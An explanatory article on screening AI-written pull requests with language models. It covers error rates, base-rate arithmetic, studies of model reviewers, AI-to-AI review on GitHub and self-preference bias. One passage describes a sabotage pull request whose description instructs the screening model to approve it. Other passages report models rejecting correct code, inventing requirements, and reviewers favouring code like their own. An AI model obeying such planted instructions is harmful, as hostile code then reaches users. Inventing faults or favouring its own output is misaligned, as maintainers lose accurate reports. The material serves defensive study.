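# Using AI models to screen AI-written pull requests, and how repeated resubmission weakens the screen

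## What a screening model does with a pull request

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy and alter. Most open-source projects are hosted on public sites, chiefly GitHub, where a stranger can propose a change to the shared version by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it, and until recently they read more or less every pull request that arrived. Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run tools and can open a pull request with little human help. Some maintainers have responded by adding a screening model, a language model that judges a pull request before any maintainer reads it.

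A project can use a model to screen pull requests, which means choosing the ones a person will read, and still have people decide which ones to merge. Merged changes become part of the code and run on the machines of everyone who installs the next release. Screening and merging are easy to confuse because the same tool can often do either, depending on its permissions.

### From opening to decision

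Suppose a calendar library crashes whenever it reads the date 29 February, and somebody tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent copies the project's repository (the folder of code and its history), edits the copy and opens a pull request.

A pull request starts with a description, written in ordinary prose, of what was wrong, what the change does and how the author tested it. Below that is the code difference, or diff, which lists every line that the change removes or adds. The description does not have to match the diff. It can mention a test that does not exist, and language models write fluent descriptions for bad diffs as readily as for good ones.

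Opening the pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic jobs that build the software with the change applied and run the project's tests. A pass is useful, but it means only that the change broke nothing the tests cover. The leap-day crash got into the library because no test covered it.

A maintainer then reads the code and comments on particular lines, for example to point out that a function already exists elsewhere, that a case still crashes, or that a test is needed. The contributor revises the code within the same pull request, CI runs again, and the maintainer has to read it again. Much of the time goes into these rounds. The blogger ezyang, who has long helped outside contributors get code into PyTorch, a machine-learning library, writes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that the worst outcome is a careful review that gets no response. The next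 worst is a reply weeks later, when the reviewer has forgotten the problem and must relearn it. Maintainers of other projects have the same complaint about AI-written code in particular. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories had rules on contributors' use of AI. The maintainers of one, Immich, ask people not to open pull requests generated with a language model, because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth.

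The process ends when a maintainer merges the pull request or closes it. When the core of a change is good and only mechanical work remains, ezyang recommends that the maintainer take over the pull request and have a coding agent finish it. If the maintainer closes the pull request, the contributor can open a new one with the same change an hour later, unless the project blocks the account.

### Four jobs for the model

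A screening model reviews a pull request after it is opened and before a maintainer first looks at it. Typically, opening the pull request starts a small program that collects the description and the diff, and perhaps the CI results and the project's contribution rules. The program sends these to a language model with instructions to judge whether the change matches its description and whether a maintainer should read it. The program then extracts the verdict from the model's text response and acts on it.

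The model receives only the material that the program collected, so if the leap-day fix breaks a function in a file the diff doesn't touch, the model can't detect the problem unless the program fetched that file too. Language models also usually generate text by sampling, which means choosing each word partly at random, so the same pull request may pass on one run and be stopped on another.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the model is used for. The mildest use is labelling, where the model only attaches a tag such as "needs tests" or "likely low quality". A wrong tag does little harm as long as somebody still reviews every pull request. In a project with three hundred open pull requests, probably nobody does, and tagging one "likely low quality" then effectively closes it without notice.

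A model may also post its objections as comments that both the contributor and the maintainer can see. If an objection is mistaken, a human contributor may waste hours trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist, and an agent will rewrite good code. If the model misses a real fault, the maintainer can still catch it, but may assume from a long list of comments about variable names that the logic has been checked too. Comments also tell contributors what to change before they resubmit, which helps dishonest contributors as well as honest ones.

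Closing a pull request is more serious, because a wrong closure loses the project a good change and perhaps the person who wrote it. The maintainers are unlikely to discover the mistake, since the closure was meant to spare them from reading the pull request. Wrongly leaving a bad pull request open does less harm, because a maintainer spends only the time it would have taken without a screen. ezyang compares GitHub's notifications to a direct-message inbox open to everyone, and contrasts this with a president, whose secretary decides which letters get through. A model that closes pull requests does the secretary's job of deciding what reaches the maintainers.

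When a model can approve pull requests for merging, wrong approvals become more harmful than wrong refusals. Many projects require one or more approvals before a change can enter the code, and if a model's approval counts towards that number, a pull request can be merged without any person having read it. A wrong approval then puts faulty or hostile code in front of users, whereas a wrong refusal only sends a good change to a human reviewer. Strictly speaking, a model with this permission is making merge decisions rather than screening, and an error rate that is acceptable for sorting a queue may be too high for this.

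### The two errors and the base rate

Counting a screening model's errors requires a standard for which pull requests should pass. Here, a pull request is sound if a well-informed maintainer of the project would want it merged, and unsound otherwise. This standard covers more than whether the code is correct. It can also differ from what the project actually merged, because real maintainers are hurried and sometimes disagree. The model can pass or reject both sound and unsound pull requests, so there are four possible outcomes.

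| | The screen passes it | The screen stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound submission** | Correct pass: a maintainer reads work worth reading | False rejection: good work goes unread |
| **Unsound submission** | False acceptance: a maintainer wastes time on it or, where the model approves merges, it enters the code | Correct stop: nobody wastes time on it |

The false acceptance rate is the share of unsound submissions that the screen passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound submissions that it stops. If the model gives a score, the project chooses the minimum passing score. Raising that minimum reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

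To estimate what share of the pull requests that pass the screen will be unsound, a maintainer needs both error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screen has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and that 750 of 1,000 pull requests are sound. The screen passes 675 sound submissions and 50 unsound ones, so about 7% of what the maintainer reads is unsound. It rejects 75 sound submissions and 200 unsound ones, so more than a quarter of the rejected submissions are sound.

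If only 250 of the 1,000 submissions are sound, the same model passes 225 sound submissions and 150 unsound ones. Unsound work now makes up 40% of the passed pile, and only 4% of the rejected pile is sound. Readers can't see any of this from a single accuracy figure. In the first case the screen is right 87.5% of the time, but a screen that passed everything would be right 75% of the time.

Maintainers discover false acceptances when they read the pull requests that pass the screen, but false rejections go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample of the rejected ones.

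### Careless, unwanted, harmful

Unsound submissions fail for different reasons, and a model that is good at catching careless work may be useless against sabotage.

Most people use "AI slop" to mean careless work, and Hora and Robbes define the term as low-quality content that people produce at scale with AI. A careless contributor, human or agent, wants to help, or at least to get a pull request (PR) merged, but does not check the work. PyTorch's maintainers encourage the use of AI, but they warn in their policy that current models easily produce "seemingly correct PRs or issues with major flaws". There is usually evidence of the fault in the diff, the surrounding code or a failed test, which a screening model can look for.

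Other submissions are correct and still unwanted. A contributor may add a feature that the maintainers never asked for and would have to support for a decade. Maintainers may also object to where the code came from. The maintainers of Aseprite, an image editor, refuse to merge code that AI wrote or co-wrote, and those of Typst, a typesetting system, turn away contributions that an AI model implemented. Of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes found, 26 discourage AI use in some form. A model cannot identify these unwanted submissions from the diff alone. It also needs the project's plans and rules and, to apply a rule about origin, information about who or what wrote the code. About one in five contributors never mention AI's involvement, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

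A pull request may also be deliberate sabotage. A diff with a working leap-day fix could also replace one of the library's dependencies with an attacker's copy under a nearly identical name. The attacker makes sure that the tests pass and that the description is helpful and polite. The description may even include a sentence instructing the screening model to approve the request. Unlike a careless author, who doesn't try to hide mistakes, an attacker chooses every visible feature of the submission for its effect on the model.

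An overall false acceptance rate can easily hide the difference between how well a screen stops careless pull requests and how well it stops harmful ones. If 1,000 unsound pull requests arrive, 990 careless and 10 harmful, and the screen stops 90% of the careless ones and none of the harmful ones, its false acceptance rate is about 11%. That would be a decent result for a tool that saves reading time, even though the screen provides no defence against attack.

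### Why maintainers want a screen now

For a long time, the effort of writing a change helped screen contributions. Contributors had to understand the codebase first, and RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, points out that the effort mostly kept out people who were not serious. People can now submit a plausible-looking contribution without understanding or effort, but reading one still takes both. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a single AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines, which is listed in the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would have needed more than forty hours to read it.

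The number of bug reports has grown in the same way. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. He said that some projects now get hundreds at once, and that many of the senders cannot answer follow-up questions about the flaws they claim to have found.

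The Linux Foundation published survey figures on pull requests in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, released on 20 October 2026. In its press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, the foundation estimates that 25% of incoming pull requests are slop, and 31% on large projects, and reports that 59% of maintainers have seen contributions grow since generative AI took off. Carter (2026), in a post introducing the report, adds that 64% of maintainers on large projects (more than 50 contributors) find that AI-assisted contributions have lengthened their reviews. Burnout has overtaken code quality as these maintainers' chief worry.

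The 25% is uncertain because it is respondents' estimate rather than a count of pull requests. Help Net Security reports 234 respondents, including both contributors and maintainers, so the results for maintainers rest on fewer answers, and those for maintainers of large projects on fewer still. Even a random sample of 234 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and this was probably not a random sample. The foundation's welcome page for its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* addressed any open-source contributor or maintainer and offered a discount on training courses as thanks. People with a grievance about slop had more reason than others to spend twenty minutes on the survey.

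There is also some doubt about what the respondents were estimating. Carter describes the 25% as "low-quality, AI-generated submissions", but Help Net Security's wording is "low quality or AI-generated", which would include an excellent change written by an agent. So the figure should not be used directly in the arithmetic above as the share of unsound submissions. It supports the looser claim that maintainers who answered believe a substantial minority of the submissions they receive are junk, and that those on big projects believe this more strongly.

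About three in four maintainers already use AI tools to help vet incoming contributions (Carter gives 77%). According to Help Net Security, they mostly use them to summarise a change or look for logic bugs. Both uses are much closer to having a model comment on a pull request than to letting it close or approve one.

In the same survey, respondents who use AI said it saves them about half of their coding time and over 40% of their reviewing time, according to Help Net Security. Taken at face value, this means a contributor can produce twice as many changes in the same hours, and a reviewer who saves 40% can read about 1.7 times as many. The queue still grows, but more slowly than the complaints suggest. However, the savings shrink on harder work, and the number of contributors is not fixed, since 71% of respondents told the foundation that AI makes them more willing to approach unfamiliar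 code. An agent that opens pull requests on its own also takes hardly any of its owner's time.

The mix of good and bad submissions also changes over time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in 2025 that slop in vulnerability reports was overwhelming the project. According to Help Net Security, by April 2026 he said that the slop had stopped and that curl was getting more and more really good reports, almost all written with AI's help. These were security reports, not pull requests, but a screen tuned to the 2025 queue would have been operating at a very different base rate a year later.

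## How accurately models judge a single submission

Researchers test a screening model by giving it code whose quality they already know and counting how often it accepts bad code and rejects good code. Published error rates range from zero to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers asked the question and which code they chose, so an error rate is hard to interpret without those details.

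### How a model reaches a verdict

In the simplest setup, a model receives a written requirement and some code in one prompt and answers yes or no. *Dockerless* (2026) lists several earlier judges that score a patch (a set of code edits) from a fixed prompt without opening the repository. The judging tool it introduces explores the repository first, so it could catch a leap-day fix that breaks a function in another file.

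Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three of Anthropic's Claude models much more to work with. Each model received the text of the issue (the bug report or request that the patch addresses) and the whole repository with the patch applied. It could also run commands, so it could write and run its own tests. The researchers withheld the official fix, the tests that would later grade the patch, and all messages from the coding agent that wrote the patch. They also blocked internet access because the official fix was public.

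A real screen usually receives the agent's description too, and a confident description of a bad patch might mislead it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested something close to this by randomly varying whether the judge received the agent's closing message. The expected rise in false acceptances did not appear, but these were ordinary messages, not ones written to get a bad patch accepted.

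Shen and colleagues told the model to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The model could comment on style, speed, security or complexity in its feedback, but could not fail a patch for them. A project that also failed patches for security problems would get different error rates from the same model on the same patches.

The model's answer also needs to be in a form that a program can read. In this experiment it was a fixed block containing "pass" or "fail", some feedback and a list of findings. Models occasionally break the format, and Shen and colleagues counted a malformed block as a refusal. If a project's script instead treats an unreadable answer as a pass, a pull request can get through the screen regardless of the model's judgement.

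Because sampling is random, a model can give different verdicts on the same input, and it does so more often when the case is close. If the model gives "pass" a probability of 0.95, repeated runs will nearly always agree. At 0.6, four runs in ten will reject the submission. Tools add more variation, because the model may test the date 29 February on one run and only read the file on the next. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports two false rejection rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same type of prompt on the same benchmark: 36.0% in the main comparison and 46.0% as the baseline of a later experiment. If those are separate runs of the same setup, at least one verdict in ten on correct code changed between them.

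### Correct code that models reject

In a study published in March 2026, Jin and Chen asked five models whether code met a written requirement. They used over 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks, and each task had one correct solution and one buggy one. The models could not run any code. They were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Most of these were already old when the study came out, and all of them are now.

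The researchers tried three prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked the model for only a yes or no. In the explain prompt, they asked for a yes or no followed by a short reason. In the full prompt, they asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. It rejected 58.5% of the correct solutions with the explain prompt and 73.2% with the full prompt, while its false acceptances fell to zero. On MBPP, a larger set of similar tasks, the full prompt raised its false rejection rate from 35.9% to 87.9%. GPT-4o rejected another 267 correct MBPP functions and stopped accepting nearly all of the 19 buggy ones it had accepted before.

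Other models' error rates changed less, or in another direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% with the direct prompt to 36.0% with the full prompt. Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when asked to explain its judgment, with false rejections falling from 35.9% to 31.1% and false acceptances rising from 6.7% to 14.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five, rejected 91.9% of the correct MBPP solutions with the explain prompt, which makes it useless as a screen whatever its false acceptance rate.

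Asking for an explanation may make the verdict worse because instructions to explain and repair a fault make a fault seem likely. The model reads those instructions before it writes anything, whereas the explanation itself can't inform the verdict, which comes first in all of these prompts. This is a guess, though it fits GPT-4o's figures. It would also reconcile them with *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. In that test, asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved results more than any other change tested. The hardware reviewers erred in the same general way as GPT-4o, rarely missing a bug but routinely rejecting correct designs.

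Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models had given for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" belonged), and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these rejections therefore take maintainers time to check, because they have to work through the code to refute a claim about its logic, whereas they could dismiss a complaint about variable names at a glance.

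Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictory answers, 93% rejected code that the explanation described as correct. Of Gemini's 147, 88% said "yes" and then listed faults. A program that extracts only the verdict misses these contradictions. Jin and Chen had more success with overturning rejections that test runs did not support, which cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

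*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) found a milder case of strictness in a model that judged resolutions of merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines and somebody has to combine the versions. In a comparison with 292 human labels, every resolution the model accepted was correct, but it accepted only 64.6% of the correct ones. The same model accepted four of five resolutions that did not parse, meaning that a compiler could not read them as Java. Five is a small sample, but a parser would have caught all of them with very little computation.

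### Wrong code that models accept

The newest measurement, from November 2026, is nearly the opposite of these results, which suggest that a screening model would err mainly by being too strict. Shen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, listed from largest to smallest, on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests, and all 90 had passed those tests. Stronger tests called SWE-ABS, followed by a check of every label, classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

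Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks and uses its tools before it answers. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%. At high effort, these rates fell to 45%, 49% and 51%. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%).

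These were hard cases by design, since every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests. The 45% therefore estimates how often a model misses faults that CI has also missed, and it doesn't apply to bad pull requests in general. Shen and colleagues also measured how common such patches are, and found that the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the agents' Django patches that pass the benchmark's own tests.

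Suppose 1,000 patches pass CI and 167 of them are wrong. A screen that accepts 45% of wrong patches and rejects 9% of correct ones lets through about 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones, so the share of wrong patches falls from 17% to 9%. It stops about 92 wrong patches and 75 correct ones, so nearly half of the patches it stops are correct. The 9% rejection rate is an average over all settings, so the true figures for Opus at high effort would differ somewhat. Such a screen could be useful for deciding what to read first, but its rejections are a poor reason to close pull requests unread.

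An Opus review cost about nine US cents on average and a Haiku review about half a cent, excluding machine rental, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

Even here, the labels are somewhat uncertain. On rechecking, the researchers changed 11 of the 90, seven of them because a test required a detail of the official fix that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Of the 55 patches they still counted as wrong, 32 failed a test that may check for something the issue doesn't require, so some of the "wrong" patches that the models accepted may have been acceptable. When the researchers excluded those 32, the data no longer established that high effort beats low effort for any of the models.

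Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through a model review. Their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate runs against the firm's interest, which makes it more believable. They also found that most rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the test had caught, while most false rejections objected to behaviour that the official fix shares. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models being evaluated, sorted the rejections, and no person validated their work.

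The Claude 5.5 models were much more lenient than GPT-4o and its contemporaries, but they were also newer, could run code, and were told not to reject on minor grounds. Any of these differences could account for some of the fall in false rejections, and no experiment has separated them. The faults also differed, since Jin and Chen used small programs with known bugs, many of them planted, whereas the Django patches were honest attempts that failed in some edge case. *RTLReviewBench* warns about this difference, because the planted bugs in its own tests had hidden the reviewers' tendency to miss real ones. So the very low false acceptance rates from March 2026 probably understate how often even those models would accept real faults.

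### Why an error rate goes out of date

If a project measures its screen on a few hundred past pull requests, the result may not stay accurate as coding agents improve. In experiments from September 2026, Li kept the judging models and their instructions fixed and gave them patches from 35 versions of one coding agent, all working on the same 250 issues. Li used tests to determine which patches had succeeded. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable versions, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks.

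In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, the judges' false acceptance rate tended to be higher for more capable configurations. The average rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The study is observational, and nobody has yet checked the patches by hand. But the pattern is plausible, since a stronger agent's failed patches probably look more like correct ones.

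The consequences show up when a maintainer tries to work backwards from the screen's output. Let p be the share of sound submissions, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share that passes the screen is then

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a).

A screen with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% passes 55% of submissions when half of them are sound, and the formula correctly gives p = 0.5. Suppose contributors then switch to a better agent, whose bad patches are harder to spot, and the false acceptance rate rises to 34%. If half the submissions are still sound, the screen now passes 62%. A maintainer who still uses the old error rates will calculate that 60% are sound, and could mistake the screen's lower accuracy for an improvement in the submissions.

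The extra false acceptances raised the pass rate by seven points, and dividing by the denominator, 0.7, turned that into a ten-point error. A weaker screen has a smaller denominator, so the error is larger. When Li corrected for a judge's errors on a new agent version using rates measured on the old one, the error in the comparison between versions was 19.5 percentage points, up from 3.8 with no correction.

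### Finding faults and checking rules

Some benchmarks measure other parts of a reviewer's job. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI review tools find the faults that human reviewers found. The researchers turned each of 234 human comments on 184 pull requests into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the comment is addressed. Each tool reviewed the pull requests, a coding agent revised the code according to the tool's comments, and the researchers ran the tests.

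Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. All four together passed 41.5%. The human reviewers score 100% only because the tests came from their comments and the researchers dropped every comment that the coding agent could not act on successfully.

Despite the low scores, two annotators who examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests judged 84% of them useful. The tools mostly raised valid points that the human reviewers had not raised. The tests can also be narrow. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit and suggested raising it, but the test checked for the name of the unlimited type, so this counted as a miss. For screening, a review from these tools with no serious objections is weak evidence that a maintainer would have none.

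*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested a narrower judgment, whether a submission broke an explicit rule such as a ban on certain libraries. Coding agents built whole programs for 20 assignments, and a model judged each submission. The model agreed with the majority vote of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.710.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

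kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave random verdicts but kept its own overall rate of saying yes. The two published figures imply that it was about 49% here, so the model's agreement with the humans was 71% of the way from 49% to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If 5 of 100 submissions break a rule and a model never reports a violation, it agrees with the humans 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero. A model that reports nonexistent violations can still have the same kappa as one that misses real ones.

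| Study | What the model judged | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, GPT-4o, HumanEval, direct prompt | Short functions against a requirement | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| The same, full prompt | The same functions | 0% | 73.2% |
| *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* | Resolutions of merge conflicts | 0% on the labelled set | 35.4% |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude 5.5 models | Django patches that had passed tests | 45–78%, by model and effort | 9% over all settings |
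| Lu and colleagues | Breaches of explicit rules | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | No verdict; faults found | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Ranking these results would be a mistake. The 85.2% accuracy on rule-breaking and the 32.1% pass rate on human comments measure different things, and one tool could have both. Even where two rows give the same kind of error, the studies started from different faults and decided in different ways what counted as good work. Only the two GPT-4o rows can be safely compared, because only the prompt changed between them.

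### What merging and closing reveal

GitHub holds an enormous number of decisions on pull requests, but whether a pull request was merged or closed is an imperfect label for whether it was good. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes statistical models that predict merging from what is known at submission. They rank pull requests moderately well, but the paper cautions that features which predict a decision do not explain it.

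The bigger problem is with the decisions themselves, because projects often leave pull requests unmerged for reasons other than an incorrect implementation. Several groups have read closed pull requests by hand from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 that projects had not merged. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, another 23% duplicated existing work, and 17% failed CI. An incorrect implementation was the main reason in only 3%.

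In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes and found no clear reason for 49.3% of the rejections. Another 17.3% of the fixes were closed after a period of inactivity, and 5.6% were functionally wrong or incomplete.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, kept only pull requests with at least one human comment, which should have removed many of those closed without explanation. Even so, of 353 rejected pull requests, 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Another 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, and 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons (a duplicate, a test, or a change that had been replaced).

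If a screen judged code perfectly and stopped only the 126 pull requests in that sample that clearly failed, scoring it against the closures would count the other 227 as misses and give it a false acceptance rate of 64%. Some of those 227 surely contained bad code that nobody bothered to criticise. A perfect screen would stop those too, so its measured rate would be lower than 64%, but there is no way to tell how much lower. A screen trained to imitate the closures would have a worse problem, because it would learn to predict which pull requests people ignore.

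Merged pull requests have a different problem, because the version a project merges may not be the one submitted. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed a reviewer's feedback or a reviewer's own edits. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 45.1% of merged pull requests changed before merging, using an earlier sample and a broader definition. A screen that rejected the original version of a pull request that was later revised may have been right, but the merge label would count this as a false rejection.

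Asking a model to work out the true reasons from the discussion doesn't fix the labels either. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) is a study of pull requests that configure servers and networks. Its main labelling model identified rejection reasons with 88% accuracy overall. But the rejections that matter most for a screen are those in which a maintainer turned the work down, and that model and a second one both marked most of these "unclear", even when the two agreed with each other.

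Reported acceptance rates depend heavily on which agents are in the sample. Abujadallah and colleagues report that projects rejected 46.41% of agents' fixes, or 1,497 of 3,225. They left out OpenAI's Codex because they could not reliably identify its contribution. Ehsani and colleagues included Codex, whose fixes had a merge rate of 82%, and found that 36% of all fixes went unmerged, about ten points lower.

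The contrast is even greater for Claude Code. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects had merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025, compared with 91.0% of similar human ones. Ehsani and colleagues found a merge rate of 59.0% for the same tool in the AIDev data. Watanabe's team had searched for pull requests that openly credited Claude Code, discarded those still open, and dropped 176 more because they could not find enough pull requests that the same people had written without an agent in the same project. Most of the remaining contributors were already known to the maintainers. The 83.8% rate fairly describes regular contributors using a new tool in early 2025, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often projects will merge pull requests from a stranger's agent in late 2026.

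Merge rates also vary with the type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements. An agent could therefore raise its merge rate considerably by submitting only documentation fixes.

### Requirements and preferences

Models judge best when they have a written requirement and can see the evidence. One such question is whether a submission uses a forbidden library, and the model that Lu and colleagues tested agreed with people fairly well on questions of this kind. Another is whether the leap-day fix stops the crash, if the model can run the code. Even then, it is wise to ask the model for the exact clause that the change violates and an input that shows the failure, as Jin and Chen recommend, because a model that has invented a requirement will struggle to quote it.

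When a request is vague, a model may judge by its own preferences. In one of Li's experiments, with customer-service agents, a judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the scoring rules ignored. Models reviewing code can do the same when a project's maintainers have not stated their priorities. Even for bug fixes, the issue text often doesn't make clear what is wanted, as the 32 disputed Django patches show.

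Some apparent problems of judgement come from missing information. A model can't recognise a duplicate from the diff alone, but the program that calls it could supply a list of open pull requests. Duplicates made up nearly a quarter of the sample of unmerged pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read.

Other decisions depend on what the maintainers want, so a model has no correct answer to find until they decide. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects rejected Claude Code's pull requests mainly because of their context, such as when maintainers preferred another solution or found the change too large, and less often because the code was faulty. A model can check that the calendar library now reads 29 February correctly, but if the fix also adds a second calendar system, only the maintainers can decide whether they want it.

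## When similar models write and review the code

A coding agent and the model that screens its pull requests may be closely related, or even the same model. This could make the screen less accurate than the tests of single submissions suggest, because a reviewer that resembles the author may miss the faults the author left in. Using a reviewer from another company probably helps if it is about as good as one from the author's own model family, but a much weaker outside reviewer can be worse than the related one.

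### Who reviews whom on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted how often AI products review pull requests that AI products wrote. They used CodAGE, a dataset of public GitHub events linked to coding agents, from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They identified authors and reviewers by text that a product adds automatically, such as Claude Code's line naming Claude as co-author, or for some products by an account that only the vendor controls. They set aside 38% of the 4.56 million candidate pull requests, nearly all because the only evidence was a branch name (the label on the contributor's copy of the code), which users can choose freely.

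That left 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The practice is new, with fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 and roughly 80,000 in the third.

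| Product that wrote the pull request | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |

Copilot, GitHub's own assistant, accounts for four-fifths of the same-product reviews. Without the pull requests that Copilot wrote, the totals are nearly even, at about 42,000 reviews by the same product and 38,000 by a different one. The most common mixed pairing is Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, with 18,114 cases.

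Three of the four products with enough data left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own work than on other products' work, the opposite of what we might expect if they reviewed their own work leniently. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on others. The fourth product, Codex, averaged about 0.9 on both. However, most of the gap comes from a few pull requests with very many comments, and the researchers did not match the two groups of pull requests for size or programming language.

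The kind of comment also varied with the agent that wrote the code. CodeRabbit, a tool that only reviews code, labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. This may be because the two agents write different kinds of changes.

The median wait for a first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed it. The gap is probably due to Copilot, which is slow (a median of 17.7 minutes) and did most of the same-product reviews. About two-thirds of the same-product reviews also lacked usable timestamps.

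Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not check whether any review was correct. They also identified products, not models. One product can run several models and two products can share one, so a review by "another product" may still come from the model that wrote the code. Their data contain only AI reviews, and people may also have reviewed many of the same pull requests. The 8.8% applies only to pull requests whose author they could identify, and they could identify reviewers more reliably than authors.

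### Favouring familiar code

A related reviewer could be too lenient for two reasons. One is self-preference, in which a model rates text more highly because it resembles the model's own. The other is correlated errors, in which author and reviewer tend to get the same things wrong. Suppose an agent fixes the calendar library by treating every fourth year as a leap year, so the library now accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. A reviewer with a strong self-preference might be able to state the correct rule and still pass the fix because the code looks right. With correlated errors, the reviewer also lacks the rule or fails to apply it, so it passes the fix even without self-preference. Renaming the variables and reformatting the code might remove the self-preference but wouldn't reduce the correlated errors.

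*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) linked self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Compared with human judges, models gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. If the same holds for code, a reviewing model would also favour code from other models that write similarly.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores with separate judgments of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including short Python programs that tests could grade. Each of 11 models compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. When exactly one answer was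 correct and a large model chose its own, that choice was right 81% to 89% of the time on the programming and general-knowledge tasks. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

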